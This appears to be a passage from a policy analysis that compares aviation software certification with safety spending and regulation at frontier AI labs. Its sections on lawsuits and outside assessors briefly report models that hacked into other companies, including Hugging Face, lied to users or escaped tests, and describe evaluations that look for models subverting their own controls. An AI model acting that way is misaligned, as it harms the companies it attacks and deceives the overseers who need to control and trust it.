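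The best evidence that effort depends on the mandate comes from within aviation, in the survey by Hayhurst and colleagues. Most respondents expected that without the rule their companies would cut MC/DC testing substantially but keep quality assurance at or near current levels. If they were right, the rule causes much of the MC/DC testing but not most of the quality assurance.

Some of the extra testing is probably due to the danger of failure rather than to approval rules. Participants at the 1974 Air Force workshop, held before DO-178 existed, estimated that testing made up a much larger share of the cost for software on which lives depend than for other software. They had no civil approval rule in mind, although the Air Force was itself a powerful buyer.

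COCOMO II gives a rough limit on how much of the gap approval can explain. In its standard breakdown, integration and testing take 31% of the effort. If certified software typically reaches 50%, certification adds at most about 19 of the 44 percentage points between that and Anthropic's 6%. Approval would therefore explain less than half of the gap, even if none of the 19 points came from the danger or from customers. With Airbus's 70%, the limit is 39 of 64 points.

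The calculation is crude because it compares labour with compute, but makers of ordinary software apparently do a lot of testing without needing approval to sell. So the lack of an approval rule can't be the only reason for a single-digit figure at an AI lab. Different ways of counting probably explain much of the rest of the gap.

### State and European law on frontier AI

OpenAI once openly called for licensing powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. US states have taken a milder approach. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators turned from liability to transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill.

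AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, frontier developers in California and New York must publish a summary of their test results, a framework that explains how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and a system card describing the capabilities and risks of each frontier model.

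Neither law requires a developer to wait for approval or do a set amount of verification. A lab could publish a demanding framework that takes hundreds of people to carry out or a modest one that takes ten. Publication may still have some effect, because customers and journalists can compare frameworks. The laws also leave out some harm, because they count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out.

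The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places special duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make them fail), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A developer doesn't need approval before release, but the European Commission can fine it and require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

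The European law comes closest to a verification requirement among the laws already in force, but it has no equivalent of structural coverage and sets no minimum number of tests or hours. To show that a lab had tested too little, the Commission would have to argue from the particular model and the state of the art, whereas an avionics reviewer can point to an objective that the developer has not met.

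### Federal control without published criteria

In spring 2026 a senior White House adviser, Kevin Hassett, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The technology industry and others in the White House resisted, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

The order that followed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. An article in Just Security argues that the administration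 could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without authority from Congress. Another article there calls the lack of compulsion the order's main flaw, because developers can refuse to take part.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department nevertheless applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which removed them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a national security review. While the restrictions were in place, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received permission for a broad launch in July.

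People disagree about what to call this. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, according to ChinaTechNews' reprint of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls it licensing in all but name. Conner (2026) uses similar language in *The Many Open Questions*, but he also wrote the think tank's article, so the two are not independent. OpenAI's launch announcement is stronger evidence, because the company said it was holding the model back at the government's request.

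Such a delay can be expensive for a lab. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day. If the two blocked models brought in a fifth of that, losing them for 18 days cost about $460 million in revenue. A lab that expected such a delay with every new model would have good reason to pay for evidence that could shorten it, much as aircraft makers do.

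However, the government has not told the public what evidence it wants. It finalised its voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and Conner found it still unpublished in October. The labs may know more. The executive order suggests that the main concern is how well a model can hack. More verification does not make a model worse at hacking, so a lab might get through the process faster by limiting who can use the model than by testing it more thoroughly.

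### The White House Accord and the outside assessors

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on several. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Each should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing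 their work.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves. Aircraft makers also do most of their own verification, but an aviation authority can refuse a certificate when the evidence is poor, while an auditor under the accord cannot stop a release. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and adding one or two people to an existing team.

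OpenAI has gone further by letting outsiders work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will examine OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. They will study training, evaluations and internal use, and check whether anyone could detect such a plan in a model's reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

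These are small projects by the standards of certified software. Apollo Research's team will put in two person-years if all six work full-time. Verifying SHOLIS, which has about 27,000 lines of program code, took about nine person-years.

The assessors' access is limited too. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

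Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise, but he welcomes it and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to start it. OpenAI could therefore also end it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. With those changes, OpenAI would still decide whether to release a model.

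### Three proposals in Congress

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards, and to require independent audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals now before Congress that would do at least part of this. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

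The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which would have required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that version would also have overridden some new state laws. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place and contains no binding federal safety standards.

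The MONITOR Act is closest to aviation law, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as external use, and would require the models to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

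| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Can it stop a release? | Does it require an amount of verification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | enacted | no | no, developers write their own frameworks |
| EU AI Act | adopted in 2024 | not in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | evaluation and adversarial testing, with no set amount |
| Executive Order 14409 | in operation, with an unpublished framework | not formally, though export controls blocked two models | unknown |
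| White House Accord | first deadline on 31 December | no | an audit and internal standards, with no set amount |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | pilot projects | no | no |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | bill | yes | independent evaluation, but no binding federal standards |
| MONITOR Act | bill | yes, approval required | whatever approval would require |
| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | yes | enough to meet standards not yet written |

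No measure in the table sets a share of staff or compute for verification, and neither does DO-178C. Aviation's high spending comes from the many objectives a developer must meet before it can sell. The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts could have a similar effect if their regulators wrote demanding criteria.

A regulator would also need enough staff to apply those criteria. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that a proposed pre-release check by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would bind developers only as far as the centre could keep pace with every frontier release. The institute thinks that, with roughly five frontier labs to cover, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

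### Two objections to approval

Critics argue that approval rules protect the leading companies. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big US labs are warning of danger just as cheaper, freely downloadable Chinese models erode their commercial lead. The warnings could still be correct, but lawmakers have reason to be careful about letting the labs write the rules.

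Part of the problem is that a fixed approval cost is a larger burden for smaller companies. If approval cost $50 million per model, Anthropic could have paid for it with less than seven hours of its third-quarter revenue, while a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would need six months of revenue.

Aviation has a milder version of the same advantage. Under AC 20-115D, a company may develop new software using DO-178B processes that the FAA has already accepted, if those processes have no known deficiencies and meet several other conditions. A newcomer should set up its processes under DO-178C.

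Size thresholds can reduce this problem. Anthropic proposes to cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI-related revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. The start-up in the example would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion on AI research. But a small company might one day build a dangerous model cheaply, particularly if training becomes more efficient.

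The other objection is that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy organisation Fathom, warns against writing "the perfect rules and freezing them in place". He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. Aviation's record supports his concern about speed, since 19 years passed between DO-178B and DO-178C, and the industry's machine learning standard is still a draft after seven years.

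But approval doesn't require detailed rules. The aviation regulations specify the required result, the standard lists objectives, and the authorities accept other methods that achieve the same level of safety. An AI law could similarly require a developer to show that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and let the regulator update its guidance every few months. Freedman's verifiers could do the testing under such a law, as independent organisations would under the MONITOR Act.

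Flexible wording would not solve the technical problem, however. An aviation authority can insist on DO-178C because companies know how to comply with it. If a regulator demanded equally strong evidence about a large neural network, it would probably keep every frontier model off the market. If it accepted today's tests, it would approve models whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict. Requiring approval now would therefore mostly lead to more of the existing tests, and to research into better ones by labs that wanted to be first to pass.

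## Liability, buyers and competition as explanations of the gap

A company may check its product carefully even when no authority has to approve it. A company that must pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and customers may refuse to buy without evidence of safety. Competition can counteract both incentives when a careful company loses sales while it is still testing.

### How a crash becomes a bill

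When an airliner crashes, official investigators examine the wreckage and flight recorders and publish what they find. On international routes, the airline must compensate the families of dead passengers up to a set amount even if nobody was at fault. Above that amount, it must pay unless it proves it wasn't negligent. The airline or its insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

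Boeing's 737 MAX shows how much a safety failure can cost a manufacturer. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge over the aircraft. About $1.77 billion of that went to airlines and $500 million to the families of the 346 people killed in the two crashes. The total is about 60 times what Harpia's whole Level A flight-control project might have cost at American rates.

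The threat of such payments gives a manufacturer a reason to do every kind of safety work, including hazard assessment and pilot training, not just verification. In both crashes, software pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. The designers had specified that the software should act on one sensor, so more testing against those requirements would probably not have exposed the mistake.

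Harm from AI is often harder to trace. A chat record can show what a model told someone who later died, but not whether the person would have lived otherwise. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) add that many labs disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to establish who should be liable. They propose documentation rules based on practices in nuclear energy, aviation software and other fields.

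As in Shavell's model, liability also works poorly when each victim loses too little to sue or when the total loss exceeds the company's assets.

### Eight states against OpenAI

State attorneys general can sue over harm spread across many people. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in separate state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), Florida had been the first state to sue the company, in June, and dozens of private suits were already under way.

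Most of the allegations concern people who used ChatGPT. The states say it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the suits also cover rogue models that hacked into other companies and lied to users. Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

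The amounts at stake could be large. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the new suits follow a template from New Mexico's case against Meta. Eight states are unlikely to win as much as nearly all of them did, but if OpenAI saw a 10% chance of an $18 billion settlement, it should be willing to spend up to $1.8 billion to remove that risk.

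It is doubtful that the money would reduce catastrophic risk. OpenAI's response to complaints about children includes parental controls, break reminders and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which it launched in August. These measures may save lives, but none would have stopped the models that broke into Hugging Face in July. A lab that fears suits over teenagers will spend first on protecting them, and it could double its safety budget without doing more research on loss of control.

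The claims about rogue models are more relevant, because a model that escapes a test could be an early sign of a more dangerous failure. The Hugging Face break-in had an identifiable victim and source, so it resembles a small crash. If courts make labs pay for incidents like that, they will have a financial reason to improve containment and monitoring, which would also help against larger failures. No court has yet decided these claims.

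The suits could also lead AI companies to promise less instead of testing more. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, and a company can answer that kind of claim either way. An aircraft maker can't just promise less, because it still has to satisfy the certification authority.

*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman saying the company wants rules for the whole industry and "not just one company". After its settlement, Meta similarly urged competitors to adopt the measures it had accepted. A company that has to pay for a precaution gains if its rivals must pay for it too, as avionics suppliers all must under a common standard.

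### Bankruptcy and insurance

Character.AI, whose service lets people talk with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Families had sued it over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

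Lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's trouble, and the company might have failed without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company named its high development costs first and then "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

The case can support either side of the argument about liability. Other companies now know that suits over deaths can help destroy a business, which should make them more careful. But people who sue a bankrupt company have to share what is left with its other creditors, and Character.AI had more than 200 parties on its list. The Walt Disney Company agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's intellectual property. If ten families each won $10 million, that payment would cover a fifth of their claims even if no other creditor received anything. A start-up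 that expects either to grow quickly or to fail therefore has less reason than Boeing to fear a large judgment.

Insurance could make the threat of liability more immediate. If insurers charged careful labs less, safety work would save a lab money every year, whether or not an accident happened. Aviation insurers can base their prices on decades of claims, and the number of people on board limits most of the loss from a crash. But AI insurers have only a short claims history, and one fault in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once.

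Several large American insurers asked regulators in late 2025 for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Specialist insurers do sell cover for AI errors. These products and exclusions mainly concern companies that use AI, and no insurer appears to have published premiums that vary with a frontier lab's safety work. Without such premiums, an exclusion leaves more of the risk with the company but doesn't help it judge which precautions are worth buying.

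*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that people who expect a safe future with AI, including President Trump, point to the threat of civil or criminal liability for companies that fail to make their products safe. The lawsuits and settlements of 2026 make that threat credible for harm to users, but they provide much less evidence that it leads companies to guard against a disaster that has never happened.

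### What buyers ask for

An airline orders an aircraft on the condition that the authorities will have certified it by delivery, and rarely inspects the flight-control code itself. The aircraft maker passes this condition down to its suppliers, so a supplier of a flight computer must hand over plans, test results and coverage records along with the product. The owner of a chemical plant needs similar evidence because the owner's engineers cannot work out whether a shutdown function meets its safety integrity level without knowing how often each component is likely to fail.

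A failure would harm these buyers directly. A crash can kill an airline's passengers and crew, and an explosion can destroy the owner's plant. Contracts for AI models also usually address the customer's own risks, such as leaks of confidential data, service interruptions and copyright claims. A bank that uses a model to write code has good reason to demand working code, but little reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital, since that harm falls outside the contract.

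Anthropic has built its business on the idea that safety and commercial success can go together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he and his co-founders wanted AI companies to compete on safety. On the front page of its share filing, the company also describes its legal structure to investors as consistent with its commitment to safety and responsibility. If business customers choose a supplier partly for its safety record, safety spending recovers some of its cost.

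Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, put enterprise revenue at 80% of the company's total in June, with more than 1,000 customers on contracts worth over $1 million a year. If the same share held in the third quarter, businesses paid Anthropic about $13.4 billion in three months. Even if its safety record accounted for only 5% of that, the record would be worth about $670 million a quarter. A weak preference for safety among buyers could therefore justify a lot of safety spending.

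However, the sales figures don't show why customers chose Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to its early focus on enterprise customers. A company with an average safety record would have won many of the same contracts if it had built good coding tools and hired salespeople early.

Anthropic's weaker third quarter suggests that customers respond to product quality. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models worked less well in practice than those of rivals. He also mentions customers' dislike of several Opus models and problems with data retention for the Fable model. The complaint about data fits the idea that businesses care about trust, but it concerns their own secrets, not catastrophic risk.

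Investors don't seem to have penalized companies for lower safety ratings either. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic, points out that an outside assessor moved the company's safety policy into its "weak" category and cut the grade again in October 2025. Anthropic's valuation then rose by more than $900 billion. This suggests that a bad grade does little financial harm, but it is poor evidence about customers, since investors may have been valuing the company's growing revenue.

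*The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon, a powerful buyer, demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models in February 2026. Anthropic refused and lost the contract. A military buyer of avionics, by contrast, can reject software that lacks safety evidence. The comparison is inexact because the Pentagon objected to rules about how it could use the models, not to testing.

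Better evidence would come from the questions large customers ask labs before signing a contract, or from interviews with customers who switched labs. A lab could publish how often buyers ask for the results of dangerous-capability tests, but none appears to have done so.

### Hunt's study of aviation

Competition in aviation is intense and airlines' profit margins are thin, so manufacturers might be expected to save money on safety. *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Hunt, 2020) examines whether they do, drawing on interviews with practitioners and an analysis of how the industry was using automation. Gupta (2020) summarizes its findings in *Research summary*.

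Hunt found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety as aviation adopted AI. Companies used AI to predict maintenance needs, plan routes and support decisions, but had not given it full control of flights. Adoption was even more cautious in military avionics than in civil avionics. Hunt saw a gentle race to the top in safety standards, but considered this finding preliminary.

Several features of the industry help to explain the result. Companies share information about their mistakes, and an accident reduces travellers' confidence in every airline. The industry also discourages companies from using safety to win customers. When Airbus ran an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it.

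That norm is almost the reverse of Amodei's plan for labs to compete on safety, though both could make sense in their own settings. Aviation authorities already set a minimum that every manufacturer must meet, so manufacturers don't need to compete for customers on safety to reach it. AI labs have no such minimum, and competition might at least raise standards at the companies that want a good reputation.

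Hunt's findings are limited evidence about competition because companies were waiting for standards and regulations before using AI in critical systems, so their caution may have come from the approval rule rather than from how they compete. His interviewees also worked in an industry proud of its safety record. The 737 MAX is a partial counter-example, because Boeing launched it in 2011 under pressure from Airbus's new A320neo and wanted to limit the extra training pilots would need.

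Aviation companies, however, compete fiercely and still verify their software heavily. If competition helps explain low safety spending at AI labs, so does the absence of something aviation has, most obviously an authority that can refuse a late or carelessly made product.

### Pledges that depended on rivals

Changes to AI labs' own promises are more direct evidence of competitive pressure. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, published its *AI Safety Index*. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. They found that the four leading American companies in the index had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits.

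The table combines the grades that the Future of Life Institute published with the description of the pledges that its researcher Sabina Nong gave to Krishan:

| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Promise to pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | now considers a pause only if competitors do the same |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | now has similar conditions |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | withdrawn |
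| Meta | D | D+ | withdrawn |

The grades are judgements, and some members of the panel are prominent advocates of strong regulation. The grades also cover much more than pauses, which is why Meta's could rise after it withdrew its promise to pause. The finding about the promises is more reliable because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

Competition alone cannot explain the wide range of grades. Anthropic and xAI compete in the same market, but Anthropic received a C+, while xAI, which showed no evidence of a meaningful safety team, received an F. Competition may limit what every lab is willing to do, but other differences between labs, such as their wealth or their leaders' beliefs, must explain why some do so much less than others.

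### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, described measures the company had to put in place before its models reached certain levels of capability, and implied that Anthropic would stop training or releasing models if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed that promise.

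Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that a careful lab that stopped alone would fall behind, lose its ability to do safety research on the best models, and leave less responsible developers in the lead.

Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial left the actual danger unclear. Some of the stronger measures might also be impossible for any single company. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Competition can't explain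 the absence of security methods that nobody has invented, so the technical explanation accounts for part of this case.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the old promise was never absolute. A footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always kept the right to change its commitments. Anthropic used to start from strong protections that it could weaken if rivals did less, whereas it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

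The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because the admission could trigger expensive measures or a pause. An aircraft maker is similarly tempted to assign its software too low a level, but the certification authority reviews the safety assessment behind that level, while Anthropic judged its own models.

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic kept all its existing protections when it dropped the promise, and undertook to try to match any competitor's better measures at a similar cost. They think the company could have gone further by committing to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a minimum would have linked the policy directly to spending. Without one, the change is weak evidence about Anthropic's budget, because a lab can refuse to pause and still hire more safety researchers.

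Competition should also discourage pauses more than any other form of safety work. If a lab doubles safety research from 6% to 12% of its R&D compute, the share left for other R&D falls from 94% to 88%, a cut of about 6%. A pause stops the affected training completely while rivals continue. Weakened promises to pause are therefore good evidence that labs fear delay, but weaker evidence that competition keeps their safety research below 10% of R&D compute.

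### Calls to slow down together

In September, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that spending on risk prevention was no longer enough, because prevention needed time to catch up with capabilities, and he warned of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably.

The call didn't mean that Anthropic would slow down first. Mowshowitz reads its share filing as a promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, with the rest of the plan depending on the whole industry. Anthropic also tells investors in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had already taken towards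 them.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accepts that the labs are trapped by competition. He told Krishan that if they stopped, competitors would in effect "get their lunch", and that only binding standards for everyone could work. But the index's reviewers criticized the labs' public calls for a joint pause, objecting that no company would move first and that nobody had defined what would trigger the pause or who would decide whether the trigger had been met.

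Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but doubts that he should decide what to do about them. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed that everyone slow down, and a slowdown could protect its lead. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused the company of trying to capture its regulators.

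In the race models, a lab can gain from an agreement that also makes everyone safer, so a sincere lab and a cynical one might propose the same rule. Their behaviour should differ when a precaution costs money and no rival has agreed to match it.

The record is mixed on that test. Anthropic introduced its stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, before any law required them, and says it could do so alone at "reasonable costs". It also lost a contract because it refused the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and pays for its new monitoring itself, but it took these steps only after its models had broken into another company. These cases show that competition doesn't prevent all unilateral spending. They also suggest a limit, since the labs paid for measures they could afford and made the more expensive ones depend on what their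 rivals did.

Labs can also influence each other for the better. After Anthropic published its first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. This made it easier for legislators to require such policies. But labs could also copy a weaker version, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse.

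### How the three explanations rank

Competition is the best supported of the three explanations. Several labs changed written promises, and Anthropic and its staff cited competitors as a reason. However, this evidence is more about pauses than budgets, and companies would rather blame competitors than their own priorities.

Liability ranks second among the explanations of the gap. The lawsuits and settlements have been expensive, and OpenAI added protections for teenagers while it faced them. For catastrophic risk, the argument is mainly theoretical, because no lab has yet had to pay for a disaster or a near miss.

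Buyer demand ranks last among the three explanations. It clearly matters in avionics, but the only evidence that AI customers pay for lower catastrophic risk is one company's strategy and sales figures that have simpler explanations.

No study isolates the effect of any of these incentives on safety spending. Aircraft makers need approval, risk lawsuits and have demanding customers all at the same time, so the high share of their spending that goes to verification can't show how much each incentive contributes. Comparing a lab's safety budget before and after a large settlement or a rival's release would be more informative, but no lab publishes its safety budget.
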